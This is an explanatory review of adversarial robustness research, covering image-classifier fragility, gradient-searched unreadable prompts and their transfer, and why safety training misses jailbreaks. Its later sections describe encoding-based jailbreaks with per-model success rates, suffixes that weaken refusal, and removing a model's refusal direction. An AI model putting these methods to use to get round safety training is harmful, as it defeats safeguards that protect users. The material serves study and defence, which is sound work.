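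An image can be close to all ten concepts at once, even though the ten sets cannot overlap. They cannot overlap because the probabilities add up to 1, so no image can have more than 0.9 for two concepts. But sets can be close almost everywhere without overlapping. Suppose a flat cut through the centre divides the space of images into a cat half and a dog half. A random image is typically only about 0.3 from the cut, however many pixels it has, while two random images of CIFAR-10 size are about 22.6 apart. Almost every image in the cat half is therefore very close to some image in the dog half.

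### Comparing 18 networks

If high dimension causes the fragility, networks that resist attacks should have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by robust accuracy. The dimension did fall as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained these networks to reduce it. A set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had a participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of photographs.

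The samples also began to look like real objects, but only for the concepts with the fewest dimensions in the most robust networks. The researchers showed samples from four networks:

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Appearance of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | Noise for every class |
| 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Noise for every class |
| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Recognisable dogs and horses |
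| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Recognisable horses, dogs and deer |

The researchers judged this by eye, so it is weaker evidence than Feather and colleagues' tests with human participants.

Samples can have a lower dimension and still vary in the wrong ways. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples varied matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance. Robust networks did come closer to natural images on one simple statistic, the balance between coarse variation and fine detail. Natural images have much more coarse variation, whereas the standard network's samples had about equal amounts of both, as white noise does. The robust networks' samples fell between natural images and the standard network's samples.

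### What the dimension figures depend on

The starting noise has a participation ratio of nearly 3,072, because every pixel value varies independently and by the same amount. If a slight change is enough for a network to classify the noise as a cat, the finished samples keep almost all of that variation. The figure of 3,060 may therefore reflect the noise as much as the network. Starting the search from plain coloured squares, which vary in only three ways, could give a much lower figure for the same network.

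For the same reason, the distance results don't independently support the dimension results. If a network forces the noise to move a long way, its samples will probably also lose more of the noise's variation. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement with photographs as starting points. The distances were slightly shorter but closely tracked those from noise, so at least the distance result doesn't depend on starting from noise.

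The human figures are also too low, because they come only from photographs, and people can recognise a cat in a sketch, a cartoon or a grainy picture. By the formula, adding noise with as much total variance as the CIFAR-10 photographs themselves would raise their participation ratio from 10 to about 40. Four times as much noise would raise it to about 230, close to the figure for the most robust networks. People might not recognise many of those pictures, but the study didn't measure how much noise they can tolerate. The gap between people and a standard network is probably real, since even 230 is far below 3,060, but the gap between people and the most robust networks is much less certain.

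Mathematically, both sets have all 3,072 dimensions. Any sufficiently faint change to a clear photograph of a cat leaves it a cat, for a person and usually for a network, so both sets extend at least a little in every direction. The participation ratio measures how evenly samples spread out, not how much volume the set fills. Thin threads running through the whole space could have a high participation ratio and pass near every image, yet fill almost no volume. Salvatore and colleagues estimated the volume only by treating the set as an ellipsoid, so the claim that the set contains exponentially many images is less secure than the claim that every image has a member of the set nearby.

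The threshold of 0.9 also excludes many ordinary photographs of cats from robust networks' "cat" manifold, because these networks usually give only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly. The mismatch is greater for CLIP, where the threshold is a similarity of 0.6, but photographs score only about 0.3 against a simple caption and white noise scores about 0.25. A lower threshold would let the search stop sooner and closer to the noise. That would probably raise the dimension most for robust networks, so part of the trend across the 18 networks may come from the choice of threshold.

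### An earlier study with the opposite trend

Two of the three researchers, Fort and Cubuk, had already measured the dimension of such sets with colleagues in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022). Instead of noise, they started from a training image of a class other than the target, and let a search change it only along a few randomly chosen directions. They then added directions until the search could reliably reach a probability of 50% for the target class.

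The method relies on counting dimensions. In a three-dimensional room, a random line will normally cross an endless flat sheet, because their dimensions add up to three, but it will normally miss another line, because theirs add up to only two. Similarly, if $d^*$ is the smallest number of random directions that lets a search reach a set, the set has about $D - d^*$ dimensions, where $D$ is the dimension of the whole input space. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, where $D$ is 3,072, every class was estimated to have more than 3,000 dimensions, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough to turn a training image into a member of any class. This supports the high figures of 2026 and answers part of the objection about noise.

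But Fort and colleagues found that better networks had higher dimensions. The dimension rose when they trained on more images or used wider networks. It fell when they shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise its training images. Networks with higher dimensions were also more robust to random noise and 15 kinds of image corruption. The one exception they found was averaging the outputs of several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

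The two studies don't contradict each other, because Fort and colleagues did not test resistance to adversarial attacks. They suggest that more data has its effect because extra examples may join regions that were separate, so that a class covers more of the space. That would help a network recognise new photographs, but it may also make the class easier for an attacker to reach. Still, the 2022 results count against any simple rule that fewer dimensions are better, because when a network memorises shuffled labels, its classes have fewer dimensions even though it has learned nothing about cats.

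The evidence in both studies is also correlational, so adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without one causing the other. A proper test would reduce the dimension directly and then attack the network. In a related experiment, Geyer et al. (2023, *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*) aligned a model's gradients with selected main directions in which the data vary, and the model then resisted gradient-based attacks better. This suggests that the directions a network responds to affect its robustness, but it isn't a direct test of the dimension of the perceptual manifold.

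### Other geometric explanations

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014 that networks are fragile because they behave almost linearly. If a score is the sum of 3,072 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, an attacker who shifts every pixel by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score adds about 9.6 to it. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 0.17. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of pixels. Salvatore and colleagues object that attacks made up of many small steps work better than a single large step, which would not happen if the network were close to linear.

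Like the example of the divided space, a second group of theories starts from the fact that in high dimensions, most points lie near the edge of any region that isn't very small. If a network mislabels even a modest share of possible inputs, most of the inputs it labels correctly are close to one it mislabels. These theories usually rely on the number of pixels or the dimension of the data. Both are the same for every network trained on the same images, so they can't explain why some networks resist attacks better than others. The dimension of the perceptual manifold, however, differs between networks, and Salvatore and colleagues see this as the main advantage of their account, because developers could try to reduce that dimension.

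Other explanations focus on directions in which real images hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin argued in 2016 that the boundary between two classes can tilt so that it runs very close to the data along such directions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026) attributes vulnerability partly to training converging poorly away from the data. This would also fit a large perceptual manifold, because if training has little influence on what a network does in thousands of directions, noise in those directions can easily end up on the "cat" side of the boundary.

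Salvatore and colleagues also argue that non-robust features can't be the whole explanation, because robust networks have smaller perceptual manifolds overall and don't just stop using particular cues. But a network that stopped using many fragile cues would need larger changes to a noise image before it classified it as a cat, which could also reduce the manifold's measured dimension. The two accounts may describe the same change, in terms of either cues or the images that contain them.

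### From images to language

The measurements cover only images. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that language models likely have a similar problem, with exponentially many gibberish sequences leading to any given next token, but they did not test this.

Counting makes part of the idea plausible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{47}$ ten-token strings, and the model has a top prediction for the next token after each one. Each token is therefore the top prediction after about $2 \times 10^{42}$ strings on average, nearly all of them gibberish. This doesn't show that the model is confident in those predictions, as the definition of a perceptual manifold requires. After a meaningless string, it might spread its probability over many tokens. Predicting one token is also a much narrower response than treating the whole string as a request for a poem. Unreadable prompts that produce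 a specific response are more direct evidence, though finding some doesn't show how many exist.

Learned embeddings are closer to the image experiments because they are continuous. *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models* (Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues, 2025) studied vectors that stand in for a word in a prompt. A program adjusts such a vector by following the gradient until, for example, an image generator produces pictures of a sombrero from it. The vector doesn't have to match any real token.

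Trabucco and colleagues trained 4,800 of these vectors for 40 concepts, using eight example pictures per concept. They used three models, which were Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images, OWL-v2, which locates objects in them, and a CLIP-style classifier. Each search started at the embedding of an ordinary word and had to stay within a fixed distance of it. When that limit was half the distance to the nearest other word, the starting word always remained the closest. The vectors worked as well under this limit as when they could move further. One vector whose closest word was "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase.

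Starting from an unrelated word worked as well as starting from the name of the concept. A single concept therefore has suitable vectors throughout the embedding space, even near unrelated words. Salvatore and colleagues describe the same arrangement for images, where every picture has a member of every class nearby.

The vectors take effect late in the text encoder, the part of the model that turns the prompt into a representation. In one example, Trabucco and colleagues started from "strawberry" and trained a vector for "sombrero". When they used only the early layers of the encoder, Stable Diffusion drew strawberries. With each added layer, the representation moved closer to "sombrero", and with all the layers the model drew a sombrero.

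They then tested whether a vector trained for one model would work in another. They translated between embedding spaces with a linear map fitted to more than 40,000 words that the models shared. The embeddings of ordinary words still worked almost as well after translation, but the trained vectors lost much of their effect. The relations between words are therefore largely the same across models, but the vectors that only a search finds have different effects in different models. If a trained vector near "cat" had captured something general about vases, it should have worked in other models too.

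Random vectors close to a word also transferred well, much like the word itself, so most of the space around "cat" seems to mean "cat", and the vectors there that mean "vase" are hard to find by chance. Misleading vectors exist near every word tested, but they may take up very little of the space, as the thin threads would in the space of images. The experiment shows how close a misleading input can be to a normal one, but not that misleading inputs are more common.

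Language models show a similar pattern. Trabucco and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Khashabi and colleagues, which found that the words closest to a learned prompt are often unrelated to the task the prompt makes the model perform. Typed prompts are limited to real tokens and can't use the points between them, so these results don't establish how often a typed prompt can have the same effect.

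## Prompts that a model can use and people cannot read

An unreadable prompt is a string that looks like nonsense to people but reliably produces a specific, coherent response from a model. It consists of real tokens, so anyone can type it, unlike the trained vectors that Trabucco and colleagues placed near unrelated words. Researchers have found unreadable prompts for harmless tasks, such as describing how stars form, but disagree about why these prompts work. Some think that a model uses the few meaningful words left in the string and ignores the rest, as a person might with a garbled message. Others have evidence that nearly every token contributes, including tokens that mean nothing to a reader.

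### How a search finds them

The search starts with a target output, such as "Worms loosen the soil", and a prompt made of arbitrary tokens, such as a row of exclamation marks. It then changes the prompt one token at a time to make the model more likely to write the target.

In each round, the searcher uses the gradient to shortlist promising swaps, runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the one that works best and starts again from the new prompt. In this invented example, the prompt is four exclamation marks, and the last two columns show the change in the logarithm of the target's probability, first as the gradient estimates it and then as measured:

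| Position | New token | Estimated change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | garden | +5.0 | +2.1 |
| 4 | : | +4.2 | +3.4 |
| 3 | xml | +3.9 | −1.0 |

The searcher keeps the colon, which makes the target about 30 times more likely. "Garden" had the best estimate but helped less than the colon when tested, and "xml" made the target less likely. The estimates change in the next round because the prompt now ends in a colon.

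A ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow 500,000 single-token swaps, but the gradient lets a typical search run the model on only 256 of them per round. The final prompt is usually unreadable because the search scores a swap only by its effect on the target, and very few strings of tokens are readable.

Shin and colleagues introduced a search of this kind, AutoPrompt, in 2020 to improve language models' performance on tasks such as judging sentiment. Zou and colleagues developed it into Greedy Coordinate Gradient in 2023 and used the new method to find suffixes that affect whether a model refuses a request. Most later studies of unreadable prompts use one of these two methods. Both need access to the model's parameters, so researchers search on open models and then try the prompts they find on closed ones.

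### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for unreadable prompts that have the same effect as a given readable one. They measured the difference between two prompts by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the replies they produce. If $P(d \mid p)$ is the probability that the model writes reply $d$ after prompt $p$, the divergence of $p$ from the original prompt $p^*$ is

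$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\bigl[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\bigr].$$

The average is over replies to the original prompt. Suppose a model has only two possible replies. The original prompt gives each a probability of 0.5, and a second prompt gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be 0 if both prompts gave the same probabilities. Unlike the distance that Liu and colleagues used to compare meanings, the divergence depends on which prompt comes first, and swapping these two gives 0.37.

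A model has far too many possible replies to list, so Melamed and colleagues drew 100 replies to each original prompt and averaged over those. Only the second term in the formula depends on the new prompt, so the search can lower the divergence simply by making the 100 replies more likely. For comparison, they showed the same replies to GPT-4 and asked it to guess the prompt. One of their examples, found with the open chat model Vicuna, gave these results:

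| Prompt | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | 0 |
| Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | 3.7 |
| How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 |

The gap is large because the divergence adds up small differences over a whole reply. In a 100-token reply, a divergence of 19.4 would mean each token was on average about 1.2 times less likely than under the original prompt. With the garbled twin, each token would be about 1.04 times less likely.

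The comparison favours the gibberish twin, because the search optimised the quantity in the table, while GPT-4 only had to suggest a plausible prompt. GPT-4's prompt also leaves out the word "two", so a person would answer it differently too. "Give two methods of aerating soil" would be a fairer test of whether gibberish can beat a paraphrase.

The twin is also less garbled than it looks. It contains "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". Another twin, for a question about problems AI could cause, includes "problem", "caused", "use" and "AI", along with most of a Russian word for "which". Someone who knew several languages could guess the original question from either twin.

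These words may come from the starting point. Melamed and colleagues ran the search on 100 prompts, starting either from arbitrary tokens or from GPT-4's guess. They then counted how often the result was closer to the original than the guess was:

| Search | Closer than GPT-4's guess |
|---|---|
| Started from arbitrary tokens | 54% |
| Started from GPT-4's guess | 92% |
| Started from the guess, with a penalty for unnatural wording | 81% |
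| Started from the guess, with only tokens common in English | 94% |

The search did little better than GPT-4 when it started from arbitrary tokens, but much better when it started from a readable guess. Excluding about 15,000 of the vocabulary's 32,000 tokens didn't make the results worse, so the foreign fragments and odd symbols aren't essential. Penalizing unnatural wording loosened the match, but the prompts still beat GPT-4's guess four times out of five.

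### Twins on other models

Melamed and colleagues then gave 100 twins found on Vicuna to other models. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 3, where 3 meant that it faithfully answered the original prompt. These are the results for some of the 14 models:

| Model | Top rating | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 17 |
| Vicuna-7B | 71 | 7 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 64 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 31 |
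| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 59 |

Gemini Pro did slightly better than Vicuna, although the search had never used Gemini. The strings contained ordinary words, which weakens this result as evidence of a code shared between models. All 100 searches had started from GPT-4's readable guesses, and a model can give a reasonable answer based on "aerate soil" without processing the rest of the string as Vicuna does. The rating is also a looser test than the divergence, because a reply can answer the question well and still differ from what the original prompt would have produced.

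In a second experiment, Melamed and colleagues started every search from arbitrary tokens instead of readable text. They used the Pythia models, which differ only in size. Prompts found on larger models worked very well on smaller ones, while prompts found on smaller models worked less well on larger ones. Transfer therefore doesn't require a readable starting point. But the Pythia models all learned from the same text in the same order, so they are more alike than models from different companies.

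### Making a model write a chosen sentence

*Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) tested how often the search can make a model write a specific sentence. The 800 targets were news headlines, harmful statements such as threats and insults, and the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles and corporate emails. Each search started from 20 exclamation marks and ran for 1,000 rounds. A prompt succeeded if the model's reply contained the exact target text.

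| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails | Harmful statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

Short target texts were much easier to produce. For texts of up to 10 tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama 2 7B. For texts longer than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% and 10%, respectively. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompt mainly influences the first few words, because each later word also depends on what the model has already written. Longer prompts gave the search more tokens to adjust, and going from 20 to 30 tokens raised Llama 2 7B's success rate on Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67%.

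The target also has to be something the model might plausibly write. The search succeeded less than 3% of the time for targets made of random tokens. Cherepanova and Zou also tried a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The search found prompts that made it state facts from the books in 36% of cases, compared with 66% for the original model, so the extra training made these statements harder to elicit but did not remove them.

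Harmful statements had the highest success rate on every model, even though both families of models had safety training. Safety training didn't necessarily make them easier to elicit, because the harmful statements and the Wikipedia sentences were more predictable to the models than the headlines and emails. The rates in the table don't correct for predictability or length. Still, safety training gave these models no visible extra protection against this kind of prompt.

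The prompts were fragile. Removing or replacing a single token stopped more than 70% of the successful ones from working, and changing two or more stopped over 90%. For the Llama 2 models, removing the punctuation stopped 97%. Part of this fragility comes from the strict test. One unsuccessful prompt was meant to produce a sentence about the second album of the Russian pop group Glukoza. The model instead wrote that an album with the same title was the second by a different Russian band. The prompt had conveyed most of the subject but counted as a complete failure.

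These results bear on Salvatore and colleagues' suggestion that vast numbers of gibberish strings lead to any given output. The search found a working string for most short targets, but the models usually replied to random tokens that the question made no sense. Working prompts are therefore a small minority of all strings, even if there are very many of them.

### Questions about garbled passages

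A model could produce a chosen sentence without understanding anything in the prompt. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a harder test, in which they garbled a passage and asked the model a readable question about it. To answer, the model had to extract information from the garbled text.

Their search looked for a string from which two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could reconstruct the original passage. It began with the passage's own words in random order, mixed with exclamation marks, and swapped tokens to make the correct reconstruction more likely. One set of passages described things that don't exist, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The other came from 100 fairly simple maths problems. Duan and colleagues tested each passage in its natural form, in its shuffled starting form and after the search. These are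 the average scores of five models that played no part in the search:

| Questions | Natural | Shuffled | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Simple maths | 88% | 27% | 54% |

GPT-4o, the newest closed model in the test, scored 88% on the invented facts and 53% on the maths. Base models could also use the garbled passages. Given eight solved examples in natural language, the base version of Llama-3-8B got 42% of the maths problems right from garbled text and 87% from natural text.

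Keywords could explain many of the answers about invented facts. One passage says the stock price of a company called GoldMine rose by 20% in the last week. Its garbled version still contains "stock", "price", "Inc." and "20%". A person asked how much the stock rose would probably find the answer too.

The maths problems are harder to explain this way. In one, someone collects seven starfish with five arms each and one with 14 arms, which makes 49 arms. If the five and the 14 changed places, the total would be 103. The shuffled passages contained all the original words, but the models got only 27% of the answers right, so the words alone weren't enough. The search doubled that figure, so it must have restored some information about which words belong together. Its objective rewarded this, because a model can't reconstruct the passage without that information.

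Duan and colleagues also used garbled text for training. They took 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, garbled them and left the answers in normal English. They trained three models on these pairs and compared them with copies trained on the readable instructions. A GPT-4o judge preferred the models trained on garbled instructions 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of the time, which is close to a tie.

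This sounds more remarkable than it is, because a model can learn a good deal from the answers alone. On a collection of standard benchmarks, Duan and colleagues also tested models trained with random or missing instructions:

| Model | Readable | Garbled | Random tokens | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.7% | 54.7% | 49.9% | 51.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.5% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 58.2% |
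| Llama-3-70B | 76.0% | 74.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |

For the two smaller models, garbled instructions were only 2 to 3 percentage points better than no instructions. The gap was almost 12 points for Llama-3-70B, which is better evidence that a model can learn from the content of garbled instructions.

In another test, models trained on garbled maths problems solved 31.8% of new garbled problems, compared with 20.6% for models trained on the readable versions. Garbled text therefore has regularities of its own that models can learn. These regularities may include simple patterns left by the search, such as the kinds of symbols it tends to insert.

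Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their garbled text always contains some of the original words. When they barred those words from the search and from its starting point, the results were much worse. So their method mostly preserves and rearranges readable information, and the evidence that it can replace that information is weak.

### Keywords or every token

Duan and colleagues tested which tokens a model uses by removing them one at a time from the garbled maths problems and measuring how much Llama-3-8B's final representation changed. Tokens from the original passage usually mattered more than the others. They concluded that models filter out the noise, extract the keywords and work out how those keywords fit together.

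They also found that the representations of garbled and natural passages became more alike as the model read the question that followed. They take this as a sign that the question helps the model put the keywords in order. But some of this convergence would happen anyway, because both inputs end in the same words.

Melamed and colleagues had expected to find keywords in their twins too, but they concluded that the twins depended on all of their tokens in a way that natural prompts do not. They replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a token that stands for an unknown word, and measured how much this changed the model's output. Replacements generally changed the output more in the twins than in the readable prompts, and on several models almost every token replaced in the twins made a difference. If a twin were a few keywords surrounded by noise, most replacements would have had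 almost no effect.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) tested this in more detail in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They searched for ten-token prompts that made a model write exactly the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia. Their main results come from 208 such prompts on Pythia-6.9B, and five other models gave similar results. First they deleted every token they could without changing the continuation. This shortened 73% of the prompts and removed about a fifth of all tokens. The prompts contained unnecessary tokens because the search has to fill all ten places, even when fewer would be enough.

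They then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens in turn. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The number of substitutes varied widely, with an average of 303 and a median of 15. Tokens with few substitutes behaved like keywords, because their substitutes tended to be related in meaning, as when "Iran" could replace "Tehran". Tokens with many substitutes were fillers. Some token had to be in that position, but hundreds of unrelated ones worked.

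Fillers help reconcile the two earlier results. Deleting a filler or replacing it with an unsuitable token changes the output, so the filler seems important in a test that uses only one replacement. The unknown-word token may be especially disruptive because it's an unusual input. But a filler carries little meaning, which fits Duan and colleagues' finding that tokens from outside the original passage matter less.

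The comparison with natural prompts also depends on how many unnecessary tokens they contain. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation. Natural language repeats information and includes many words that a model doesn't need to predict what comes next. An unreadable prompt has room for only a few tokens, so each may matter more on average even if none has a hidden meaning.

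Rakotonirina and colleagues could almost never delete or replace the last token of a prompt without changing the continuation completely. That token also formed a natural pair with the first word of the continuation, while most neighbouring tokens inside the prompt never occurred together in the model's training data. For instance, a prompt that ended in an opening quotation mark led to a quoted film review. The evil-twin test covered only the first six tokens, so it could miss this effect in longer prompts.

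Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found a similar imbalance in 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and in a small model trained on children's stories. When they removed tokens one at a time, one token had a far larger effect than the others, and it was often a punctuation mark, typically at the end. In one prompt for the story model, removing the final full stop caused a divergence of 16.2, compared with 2.8 for the next most important token. Removing the full stop from the readable original caused a divergence of 14.8. Without the full stop, the model would continue the sentence instead of starting the next one. These results substantially qualify the earlier claim that twins depend on all their tokens.

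Word order matters, so the simplest keyword account also fails. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled all the tokens except the last, the overlap between the new continuation and the old one was only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. They think shuffling breaks up some neighbouring tokens that work as units, such as the two halves of a word.

The parts of a prompt sometimes combine much as words do in ordinary language. One prompt led the model to write about the largest city in Arizona. When Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced "Phoenix" in the prompt with "Toronto", the model wrote about the largest city in Canada. But only about 3% of replacements changed just one word of the continuation, and the new word was closer in meaning to the replacement token in only 59% of those cases.

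How much keywords matter probably also depends on where the search starts. Duan and colleagues started from the words of the passage, and the transferred twins started from a readable guess, so both starting points already contained keywords. Cherepanova and Zou started from exclamation marks, and their prompts shared only about two of 20 tokens with the target. The number of shared tokens was not significantly related to success, but counting exact matches misses related words. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", which never appeared in the targets, and a prompt for a sentence about a street in Minneapolis contained "Road" and "Minnesota".

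The evidence favours a modified keyword account. Much of the effect comes from related words and a well-chosen last token, and the remaining tokens help in ways that depend on their position and neighbours. These prompts may be less opaque to people than their name suggests. The four researchers on the Rakotonirina study marked which tokens looked important after seeing both the prompt and the continuation. The tokens they marked had a median of two substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. But judging a prompt after seeing its effect is much easier than predicting the effect, and four specialists aren't typical readers.

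### What happens inside the model

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) found large differences between the effects of readable and unreadable prompts inside two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. This suggests that the models do not simply discard the noise in an unreadable prompt. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place is on, given prompts written by people, five-token prompts found by AutoPrompt, or trained vectors that match no real token.

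OPT-1.3b answered correctly 28.8% of the time with the human prompts, 46.1% with the AutoPrompt prompts and 58.0% with the trained vectors. The AutoPrompt strings were far less predictable to the model as text than the human prompts, yet it answered more accurately after them. The comparison is uneven because both search methods learned from up to 1,000 solved examples for each type of fact, which could reveal what kind of answer the task expected. One effective prompt for naming continents included the word "Antarctica", which strongly hints that the answer should be a continent.

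Kervadec and colleagues then compared which of the models' internal units each type of prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's type from the activity in any layer. Units typical of human prompts responded mostly to ordinary words such as "why" and "really". In the smaller model, many units typical of AutoPrompt strings responded to programming terms and symbols.

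This last result rests on only four units in each model that met the criteria for being typical of AutoPrompt strings and strongly influencing the output, although looser criteria gave similar results. In the larger model, these units responded to more ordinary words, and the overlap between types was higher. The difference may therefore shrink as models grow, but two small models are not enough to establish a trend. Kervadec and colleagues say they can't explain how units that respond to code and symbols would help a model name a continent.

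The 2025 study by Melamed and colleagues suggests that these differences matter less than they seem to. The researchers also found that a classifier could tell unreadable prompts from readable ones by the model's internal activity. But when they set the features that best separated the two types to zero, the change affected both types about equally in most layers. If unreadable prompts worked through a separate mechanism made up of those features, the change should have affected those prompts more.

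They also estimated what the model would predict if it stopped at each layer. In instruction-tuned models, a readable prompt and its unreadable twin gave similar predictions in the early layers, different ones in the middle layers and similar ones again in the last few. The two prompts lead to similar replies through partly different internal states. This fits the fragility of many unreadable prompts, since a small change might have little effect on one set of states and a large effect on the other.

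### Newer models

All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, several of which were small even then. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often unreadable prompts would work on a current system.

More recent work has looked at prompts that people can read but that have nothing to do with the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had one language model write instructions about tone, ritual or character, and filtered out any that mentioned the subject of the task. They kept the highest-scoring instructions, had the model write variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds. With the best of these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8% with a standard instruction to reason step by step and 68.0% with prompts that another program had tuned for each task.

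This extends Webson and Pavlick's finding that irrelevant instructions can work as well as proper ones, but it doesn't show that they have a hidden meaning for the model. With the standard instruction, the model scored only 33% on one set of maths problems, which is low for its generation. Something unrelated to mathematical ability, such as the length or format of its answers, may have lowered its score, and an instruction about style could correct that. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, also showed no advantage, averaging 42.7% with the irrelevant prompts and 43.8% with the standard one.

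Batorski and colleagues also found irrelevant prompts that made models choose the first answer more often than a direct order to do so. The model that wrote these prompts had instructions to use themes of being first, so a reader might well notice the hint.

Gradient searches can also produce readable prompts. *Prompts have evil twins* found that a penalty for unnatural wording made twins more fluent but somewhat less accurate. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) reports that searching for prompts that change a model's persona gives more readable results when the search starts from a readable instruction, and that these prompts still steer the model well. Defences that look for unreadable text can therefore miss prompts that look like ordinary language but have unexpected effects on a model.

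## Why safety training misses requests the model still understands

When an adversarial prompt gets a relevant, detailed answer to a forbidden question from a model with safety training, the model must have used the content of the question, so it cannot have misread it completely. This differs from a network that labels a lion "library", which gives a wrong answer. The model may still have missed that the question was harmful, in which case developers need to improve how it recognises harm. If it registered the harm and answered anyway, it already had the information needed to refuse, and the problem lies in how it uses that information.

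### Forms of language that safety training did not cover

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes a cause called mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers an enormous variety of text, while safety training uses a much smaller and more ordinary selection. A model can therefore learn to follow requests in forms such as encodings, minority languages or odd spellings and formats without learning to refuse harmful ones written the same way.

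They tested this on 32 harmful requests, drawn from those that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to test their own models. In plain English, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each answered 3% of them and Claude v1.3 answered none. Wei and colleagues then put the requests into an encoding that computers use for data, and asked for replies in the same encoding:

| Model | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
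| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 was protected because it couldn't follow requests in the encoding, even harmless ones. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and it answered about a third of the harmful requests. Wei and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can have weaknesses that a less capable one lacks, unless its safety training expands along with its abilities. Scale doesn't always make a model more vulnerable, though, since role-play prompts worked much better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4.

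The table also shows that safety training carried over to the encoding more often than not. The unfamiliar form of the request only partly explains the failures. When the request was encoded but the model could reply in plain English, GPT-4 answered only 9% of the requests and Claude answered none. Wei and colleagues think the words a model has already written influence whether it goes on to refuse, so an unusual form of reply can also weaken refusal.

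Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other kinds of adversarial prompt worked on it. Mismatched generalisation would explain this if safety training protects mainly the forms of prompt it covers. But Wei and colleagues had no access to the companies' training data, so they could confirm the explanation only indirectly. They also describe a second cause, competing objectives, in which a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions and continue text naturally conflict with its training to refuse. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on both ideas, but describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

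### A direction that controls refusal

Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can look for the signal that makes it refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. A chat model receives the user's text inside a template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its representations at the template tokens that follow the instruction. For a given layer and token, the refusal direction is the difference between the two averages,

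$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} x(p),$$

where $x(p)$ is the representation of instruction $p$, $H$ is the harmful set and $S$ the harmless one. Each combination of layer and token gives a candidate. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that affected refusal most on a further set of instructions while changing the model's other behaviour least.

They could then add the direction to a representation or remove it. With $\hat r$ as the same direction scaled to length 1, the two operations are

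$$x' = x + r \qquad\text{and}\qquad x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r .$$

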